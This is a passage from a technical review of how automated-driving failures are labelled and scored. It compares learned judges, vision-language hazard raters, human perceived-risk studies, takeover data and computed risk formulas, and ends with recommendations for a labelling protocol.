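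Accuracy is misleading here. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 76.7% of the samples at one threshold, but a program that called every drive reasonable would do equally well. Its AUC shows that it could not distinguish reasonable drives from failures at all. DriveJudge-8B's best accuracy, 84.0%, is about 7 points above the 76.7% baseline, and its AUC means that it still ranks a failure above a reasonable drive in about one in five comparisons.

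On the pairs of paths, DriveJudge-8B agreed with people 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS. Sun and colleagues first removed 304 pairs they considered ambiguous, which made the test easier than the original. Choosing the path closest to the human driver's agreed with people 70.5% of the time. Each pair included the human driver's own path, so this method always chose it.

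### Reasonable driving and dangerous driving

Sun and colleagues' choice of samples puts EPDMS at a disadvantage. Every stretch of driving they included scored low on at least some of the rules, so the many ordinary drives that both the formula and a person would approve of are missing. The AUC of 57.67% shows that EPDMS is poor at sorting difficult cases, but it doesn't measure the formula's agreement with people over a normal day's driving, which is probably much higher.

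The choice of rules hardly matters for comparing whole systems. Sun and colleagues scored eight versions of current planning software with both metrics. DriveJudge gave all of them higher scores than EPDMS did, but the two rankings differed only in the order of third and fourth place. Context matters much more for deciding whether a particular moment was a failure, which testers have to do when they search for critical states.

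The annotators' judgements also differ from what a safety tester needs, because they rated whether the driving was reasonable rather than whether the situation was dangerous. A failure could involve lane keeping, traffic rules, progress, comfort or the distance kept from others, so dawdling on an empty road would be unreasonable even though it isn't dangerous. If a driver brakes hard because a child runs out, DriveJudge's question would make the scene a success, while a danger label would make it critical.

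This limits what we can learn from the study about measures such as time to collision and RSS. The human drivers in NAVSIM scored almost perfectly on time to collision and lost marks mainly on lane keeping and progress. If the same is true of DriveJudge's samples, which come from a different collection, human judgements differ from EPDMS mostly on lane keeping and progress. People might agree much more with a time-to-collision formula if asked about danger.

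Finally, all the samples show human drivers, and the tests replay recordings in which the other traffic cannot react. Software can fail in ways that people rarely do, such as driving on as if a pedestrian were not there. Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a reward for training driving software, but they have not tried it.

### Vision-language models as hazard raters

Newer models do better when the question is directly about danger. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) compared six of them with three people on real footage, mostly from dashboard cameras. Both the models and the people received 31 frames covering five seconds and were not shown what happened next. They had to decide whether to issue a warning at that moment and rate the risk on a five-level scale from none to critical.

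The main measure compares risk ratings for two moments in the same clip, 1 second before and 0.5 seconds after the point annotators marked as the start of the hazard. A rater scores 1 for rating the later moment riskier, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. People averaged 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came closest, each scoring 0.06 lower, and the other models scored 0.14 to 0.18 lower. These scores are not comparable with DriveJudge's, which are based on comparisons between different drives rather than moments within a clip.

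Some models warned too early and others too late. One second before the marked start, Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of clips and people in 25%. Half a second before the accident, people warned in 84% of clips, Kimi-K3.1-Pro in 59% and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL in 19%. If a failure search used these warnings as its reward, a model that warned too early would reward the search for finding harmless traffic, and one that warned too late would give it no guidance until a crash was almost certain.

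The marked start of the hazard is also an imperfect standard. In 29% of the clips from the main accident collection, most human raters warned before it. Some of these warnings were probably false alarms, since most raters also warned early in 10% of the clips without a hazard, but the difference suggests that people often notice trouble before the marked start. A classifier trained on such timestamps would learn to ignore those early signs.

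Vasileva also checked whether the models were reacting to the hazard or only to a busy-looking road. Video-editing software produced two altered versions of each of 207 accident clips, one with the road user involved in the accident removed and, as a control, one with only that road user's colour changed. Removal lowered the models' warning rates just before impact by 16 to 62 percentage points, so the models were responding at least partly to the hazard. Some of the remaining warnings came from failed edits that left the road user visible, but the models that warned more readily also kept warning when the removal had worked and people could see no cause for alarm.

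Small models are a much poorer substitute for people. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 500 still images of roads in Bangladesh, which people had labelled for hazards. The models were right about whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of the images, but answering "yes" every time would have been right in 89.0%. They did especially badly on the timing of the risk. People judged it to be *latent* in 404 images, meaning it might develop later, for example because a bus was hiding part of the road. The best model gave the right timing in 12.4% of all images, and one model never chose "latent".

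Still images make timing and severity hard to judge because they don't show how fast anything is moving, and each image had only one initial annotator. The model with the highest overall accuracy on severity (61.2%) misclassified all 58 images that people had put in the most severe class. A tester who used that model's answers as inexpensive labels for training a danger classifier would still have no correctly labelled examples of the worst hazards.

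## How reliable are human danger labels?

A danger label records *perceived risk*, or how dangerous a scene seems to the person labelling it. A safety tester wants to know the *crash risk*, meaning how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. The two can differ. A passenger may be frightened by a close pass that was never going to end in contact, or sit calmly in a car whose software has failed to detect a stopped truck.

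### The link between perceived risk and crash risk

The most direct evidence comes from Vasileva's dashcam study, in which people usually warned of danger half a second before a real accident and seldom did so in clips without a hazard. But a warning half a second before the crash comes too late to help a tester find the mistake that led to it.

Models of perceived risk provide weaker evidence over longer periods. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) compared four models with people's ratings. One of them, adapted from a model of actual collision risk, multiplies the probability of a collision by its energy. In a driving simulator where cars merged ahead and braked, it explained 90% of the variation in average ratings between events, as much as the best of the other models. In a second experiment, where obstacles suddenly appeared on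 or beside the road, it explained only 50%.

Even the 90% figure is limited evidence, because the researchers tuned the model's parameters to the ratings. It suggests that people rank merging events roughly as a collision model would, but a driver could rank every event correctly and still overestimate every risk tenfold. Drivers also have few crashes to learn the true probabilities from. He et al. cite earlier work arguing that people cannot keep track of such rare events, and propose that people instead judge how hard a collision would be to avoid.

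### What makes a scene feel dangerous

Their own model measures *collision avoidance difficulty*, the smallest change in the ego vehicle's velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take it off a collision course. Suppose the ego vehicle is 40 metres behind another car and closing at 10 m/s, and both cars are 1.8 metres wide. Braking to match the other car's speed would change the ego vehicle's velocity by 10 m/s. Steering would take a smaller change, because the ego vehicle has 4 seconds to move 1.8 metres sideways, which requires a sideways speed of about 0.45 m/s. The difficulty is therefore about 0.45 m/s, and it rises to about 1.8 m/s when the gap is 10 metres.

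The model then adds an imaginary velocity that brings the vehicles together, because the other driver might brake or swerve and the ego vehicle's control is imperfect. It also gives the difficulty more weight at higher speeds, where a crash would be worse.

With these adjustments, the model explains 90% of the variation in average ratings in both experiments. Without the allowance for uncertainty, it explains 58% for merging and 81% for obstacles, so people seem to rate what might happen as well as what is happening.

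This matters for the boxed-in car, because a labeller may feel some risk from the cars alongside even while everyone stays in lane. The obstacle experiment suggests the same. *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) reports that only seven of its 77 obstacle positions were in the path of a car driving straight on, and that a model that considered only obstacles directly ahead explained 38% of the variation in average ratings. Human labels probably reduce the value gap's false alarm for the boxed-in car without removing it.

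Distance also seems to influence people more than braking. An earlier formula from the merging experiment, which He and colleagues used as a baseline, predicts a rating from 0 to 10. Reducing the smallest gap during the event from 25 to 5 metres adds 4.0 points to the predicted rating, while increasing the other car's braking from 2 to 8 m/s² with the same smallest gap adds 1.2.

Braking can matter far more than that for whether the cars collide. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 5 metres apart, and the ego vehicle responds after half a second and can brake at 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 0.3 metres before the ego vehicle stops closing in. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it, because it would need a gap of nearly 14 metres to avoid a collision. People may still have good reason to react to the gap, because a driver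 who follows at 5 metres depends on the car ahead not braking hard. Their ratings are then closer to the RSS safe distance than to time to collision.

### One rating for six seconds

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of perceived risk covered here. In it, 2,164 people watched simulated motorway drives from the viewpoint of an automated car's user. The 105 events included hard braking ahead, vehicles merging and the car itself joining the motorway. Each event consisted of five or six clips, each six seconds long, and participants rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. After quality checks, 141,628 ratings remained.

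A rating of the worst moment doesn't reveal how long the danger lasted. The researchers therefore estimated a curve of perceived risk over time, in three steps:

1. They placed a response curve at each scripted event, such as the moment a neighbouring car started to brake. Each curve rises quickly and falls slowly.
2. They took the shapes of these curves from a separate simulator experiment, in which 25 people squeezed a pressure sensor to show how much risk they felt.
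3. They scaled and combined the curves so that the highest point in each clip matched the rating.

The ratings leave out how risk changes during a clip. In one clip, the car followed another closely throughout, and in another, the car ahead braked. The estimated peak risk was similar, at 5.41 and 5.11. But the average over the six seconds was 5.41 for close following and 2.78 for braking, because the risk in the braking clip rose and fell.

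One number per clip certainly hides this kind of difference, since a maximum cannot determine an average. The size of the difference is much less certain because it depends on the assumed shapes. The researchers tested their method on nine events from the simulator experiment that they had not used to set the shapes. The method used little more than the highest value in each six-second stretch and reproduced the pressure readings with an average error of 0.29 points.

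That test is weaker than it looks. In the 2023 paper, He and colleagues reported that participants in the same simulator experiment had pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern, whatever the risk at that moment. The researchers concluded that the readings contained no reliable information about timing. If participants did press in a fixed pattern, shapes fitted to half of the events would match the other half even if their feelings had followed a different course.

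Pupil size is a more independent check because people do not control it deliberately. Its median correlation with the estimated curves was 0.79 at the best time shift, but the correlation was statistically significant in only four of the nine events.

The problem affects any tester who labels clips and then copies each label to every state in the clip. At ten states per second, a six-second clip produces 60 training examples. For the braking clip, many of these would come from moments when people felt little risk. The human-label reward adds up danger scores over time, so it would then be almost as high for a brief scare as for six seconds of dangerous following.

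Du and Driggs-Campbell avoid this by labelling single states, but a single state can fail to show how the scene is developing. He et al. trained a neural network to predict their risk curves from the vehicles' motion. The network relied more on closing speed and braking when risk was rising, and more on distance and speed when risk was falling. The assumed curve shapes may explain some of this difference, but the same gap plausibly feels more dangerous while it is shrinking. A labeller should therefore see the few seconds before a state but label only that state.

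The network's average error on events it had not seen was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for the avoidance-difficulty model. This suggests that a classifier given positions and speeds can learn what the average person finds dangerous, at least on a simulated motorway.

### How far people differ

Average ratings hide large differences between people. The avoidance-difficulty model explained 90% of the variation in average ratings for merging, but its typical error for a single person's rating was 2.25 points on the ten-point scale. He et al. had already rescaled each participant's ratings to cover the full range, so the error isn't simply due to some people avoiding high numbers. Part of it comes from the model, but much of it probably comes from people disagreeing or rating inconsistently.

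A spread of this size matters when people can answer only "dangerous" or "safe". Suppose ratings of a scene form a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and people call a scene dangerous if they would rate it above 5. About 31% of people would call it safe, and two randomly chosen people would agree only 57% of the time. A majority of three people would call it safe 23% of the time, and a majority of nine 11% of the time. If the average were 9 instead, a single labeller would call the scene dangerous 98% of the time.

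Some of the differences between raters are systematic. In the earlier formula for the merging experiment, women's ratings were 0.47 points higher than men's, and 20 years of holding a licence lowered a rating by about 0.8 points. These effects are small compared with that of distance, but they could change the label of a borderline scene. A labelling team of young engineers may set the boundary differently from the car's future passengers.

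Chen and colleagues fitted a separate risk model to each of the eight drivers in the obstacle experiment. Their model, PODAR, imagines a collision at each future moment, estimates the damage from the vehicles' masses and speeds, and reduces it for collisions that are further away in time or space:

risk = k × damage × e^(−A × time) × e^(−B × distance)

The perceived risk is the highest value over all future moments and road users. The constants A and B determine how quickly a driver discounts distant threats, k scales the damage, and a fourth parameter sets how many seconds ahead the driver looks.

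The same drivers also gave different results in different tasks. Their steering suggested that they looked 4.2 seconds ahead on average, but when they had to say how much steering they needed, the average was nearly 6 seconds. The researchers chose these times by inspecting the data, and eight drivers are too few to represent the public. Still, the result suggests that a label can depend on whether a person reacts to a scene or describes it.

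Studies often discard data on which people disagree, so the remaining ratings cannot show how often ordinary labellers would agree. Jahangirova and colleagues dropped the questionnaires on which people agreed least. A study by He and colleagues discarded a person's ratings for an event if their correlation with the group average was below 0.3. This removed about 22% of the 181,776 ratings that a complete set from 2,164 people would contain. Some of those people were probably not paying attention, but others may have noticed a different danger.

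The danger classifier's variance term measures uncertainty about the network's prediction, not disagreement between the people who label the scenes. If people split evenly over a familiar kind of scene, a well-trained network can predict 0.5 with very little variance, and the search then treats that score as reliable.

### Control and takeovers

How safe people feel also depends on whether they have control. In the simulator study by Birchler and colleagues, people felt safer when they could control the car's speed (p = 0.013), which someone watching a recorded drive cannot do. As He and colleagues note, their own participants could not intervene and felt no motion, and a sense of control may be part of perceived risk. The same state could therefore get different labels from a passenger, a safety driver and someone watching a screen.

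Takeover labels seem to avoid this difficulty, because the person is in the car and acts on their judgement. Collecting them also takes no extra work. But a takeover shows only that someone was unwilling to let the car continue. Tesla users report taking over because they are uncomfortable, and a driver may also take over to change route or to politely let someone pull out.

The absence of a takeover is no better as a label for safety. He et al. warn that people who misjudge the risk may intervene unnecessarily or fail to recognise when they need to intervene. The second error is particularly likely with software that usually drives well, because the driver has little reason to expect a failure.

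Researchers have begun to filter out takeovers that were not caused by a failure of the driving software. This filter requires a definition of failure, which the takeovers were supposed to supply. In simulation, a tester can instead return to the moment of the takeover, let the software continue and count how often it crashes. The tester then uses takeovers to choose which moments to test, and crash rates to label how dangerous those moments are.

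### A computed substitute for raters

If human labels are so variable, a formula for perceived risk might replace them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, use one to train a network that picks out dangerous scenes from large collections of recorded traffic. They multiply two quantities:

- A *driver risk field* represents where a driver would expect trouble. It is strongest just ahead of the car, fades with distance and to the sides, and reaches further ahead at higher speeds.
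- A *collision cost* represents how bad a crash would be, based on the other vehicle's speed and the difference between the two vehicles' speeds.

The score rises slowly because it uses logarithms. For a car of 1.5 tonnes, doubling the speed difference from 10 to 20 m/s quadruples the energy but raises the corresponding term by only about 13%. This keeps extreme values from dominating the score, but it also makes the score a poor measure of how severe a crash would be.

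The network learns to predict these scores from the traffic's recent movements, so it can rank new scenes quickly. Xiong and colleagues trained it on one collection of drone recordings and tested it on another, FLUID, where it reached an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.726 for PODAR and 0.676 for time headway.

The meaning of this AUC depends on FLUID's labels, which Xiong and colleagues describe as real-world risk labels. For *FLUID*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) recorded about five hours of traffic at three intersections in the Chinese city of Xuancheng. They count an encounter between two vehicles as a conflict if the time to collision falls to 2 seconds or less and the vehicles enter the area where their paths cross within 4 seconds of each other. Nobody rated how dangerous the encounters seemed, and very few can have ended in a crash.

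The AUC of 0.792 therefore measures how well one formula predicts another. Such a prediction can help find conflicts in recordings, but it doesn't show that the risk field matches drivers' perceptions or that high scores lead to crashes. Xiong and colleagues show one rear-end collision in which the score rose for three seconds and peaked near the impact, but one case doesn't establish a general pattern.

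Required deceleration normally rises as time to collision falls, yet its AUC was only 0.493. The researchers may have calculated it for different moments or pairs of vehicles than those used for the labels, which would make the comparison unfair. Dangerous scenes also seem to have been common in the test. Post-encroachment time ranked scenes no better than chance, yet its average precision was 0.601, which suggests that about 60% of the scenes were positive. Of the 1,000 scenes that the network ranked highest, 79.9% were positive, compared with the roughly 60% expected from choosing at random. A real collection of mostly uneventful driving would be a much harder test.

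### Learning from comparisons

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, train a risk score on pairs of moments instead of numerical ratings. For each pair, the network learns that one moment is more dangerous than the other. If their scores are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the first is more dangerous is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

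Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the moment known to be more dangerous usually scores higher.

Nobody compares the moments by eye. The researchers create the pairs with three rules:

1. Within a drive that ends in a crash or near-crash, a later moment is more dangerous than an earlier one.
2. A moment from such a drive is more dangerous than a moment from an ordinary drive.
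3. A moment becomes more dangerous if the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises and everything else stays the same.

Pairs determine only the order of the scores, so the researchers also tie the scores for moments around impact to a fixed high value. They used 180 dangerous and 129 ordinary sequences from the 100-Car study, which recorded about two million miles of everyday driving in the United States.

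The score was then tested as a collision warning on crashes from SHRP2, a separate, larger driving study. At settings that caught at least 90% of dangerous events, the average false-alarm rate was about 14%, compared with 24% for the best existing measure. With at least 90% of warnings correct, the average warning came 5.96 seconds before the end of the event, compared with 2.63 seconds.

This is much better evidence of a link to crash risk than Xiong and colleagues provide, because the test uses real crashes from a study not used in training. But the ordinary drives in the 100-Car data were unusually easy to recognise because the researchers excluded any with braking above 1.5 m/s². The network therefore never had to learn that a driver can brake firmly and remain safe. A tester would need to know how often the score gives false alarms when drivers brake firmly but safely.

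The first two rules also build hindsight into the score. They rank a harmless moment several seconds before a crash as more dangerous than any moment of an ordinary drive, even though the two may look the same. This may partly explain the long warning times. Human judgement may still influence the score through the near-crashes, since Li and colleagues don't report how these were identified.

The method does not transfer easily from simulation to real drives. A network trained only on simulated pairs scored about 0.20 on real drives, compared with 0.97 for the full method. Simulated pairs did help when real data were scarce, raising the score from 0.71 to about 0.84. Transfer from real drives to simulation may also be difficult, so a tester who uses a score learned from real crashes to guide a simulated search should first check it on simulated crashes.

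People could make these comparisons too, by choosing the more dangerous of two scenes. They wouldn't have to agree on where danger begins, the point at which yes-or-no labels are least reliable. But comparisons alone can't show whether either scene is dangerous, so the tester would still need some crashes and some clearly safe drives to fix the two ends of the scale.

### What a labelling protocol should record

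The most important thing to record with a danger label is the exact question the labeller answered. "Would you feel unsafe here?" is about perceived risk, "Will these vehicles collide within five seconds if nobody changes course?" calls for a forecast, and "Has this car made a mistake?" is about fault. The same scene could reasonably get a different answer to each, so a tester cannot combine the answers as if they were the same label.

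The protocol should also describe the raters' driving experience, any involvement they had in developing the system, and what they saw. An overhead view shows a car approaching from behind that a person in the driver's seat might miss. The protocol should also separate raters who could control the car from those who only watched.

Raters need to give two labels because knowing what happened next can affect their judgement. They can first judge a moment without seeing what follows, which shows whether the danger was recognisable at the time. After watching the rest of the run, they can mark when it first went wrong. The first label suits a classifier that scores scenes as they happen, and the second helps an engineer find the mistake.

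Having nine people label every state would be expensive, but a tester can have several people label a random sample and the states that the classifier scores close to 0.5. The dataset should keep every individual answer, including any the tester later excludes, with the reason for excluding it. The classifier can then learn the share of people who called a state dangerous. If seven out of ten did, the target would be 0.7, and cross-entropy loss works with such targets unchanged.

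In simulation, testers can also check the labels by restarting each of a few hundred labelled states 100 times, with slightly different behaviour by the surrounding traffic, and counting the crashes. This is impossible on a real road. If states labelled dangerous lead to crashes no more often than those labelled safe, the labels may still help make passengers comfortable, but they are a poor guide for a search meant to find crashes.
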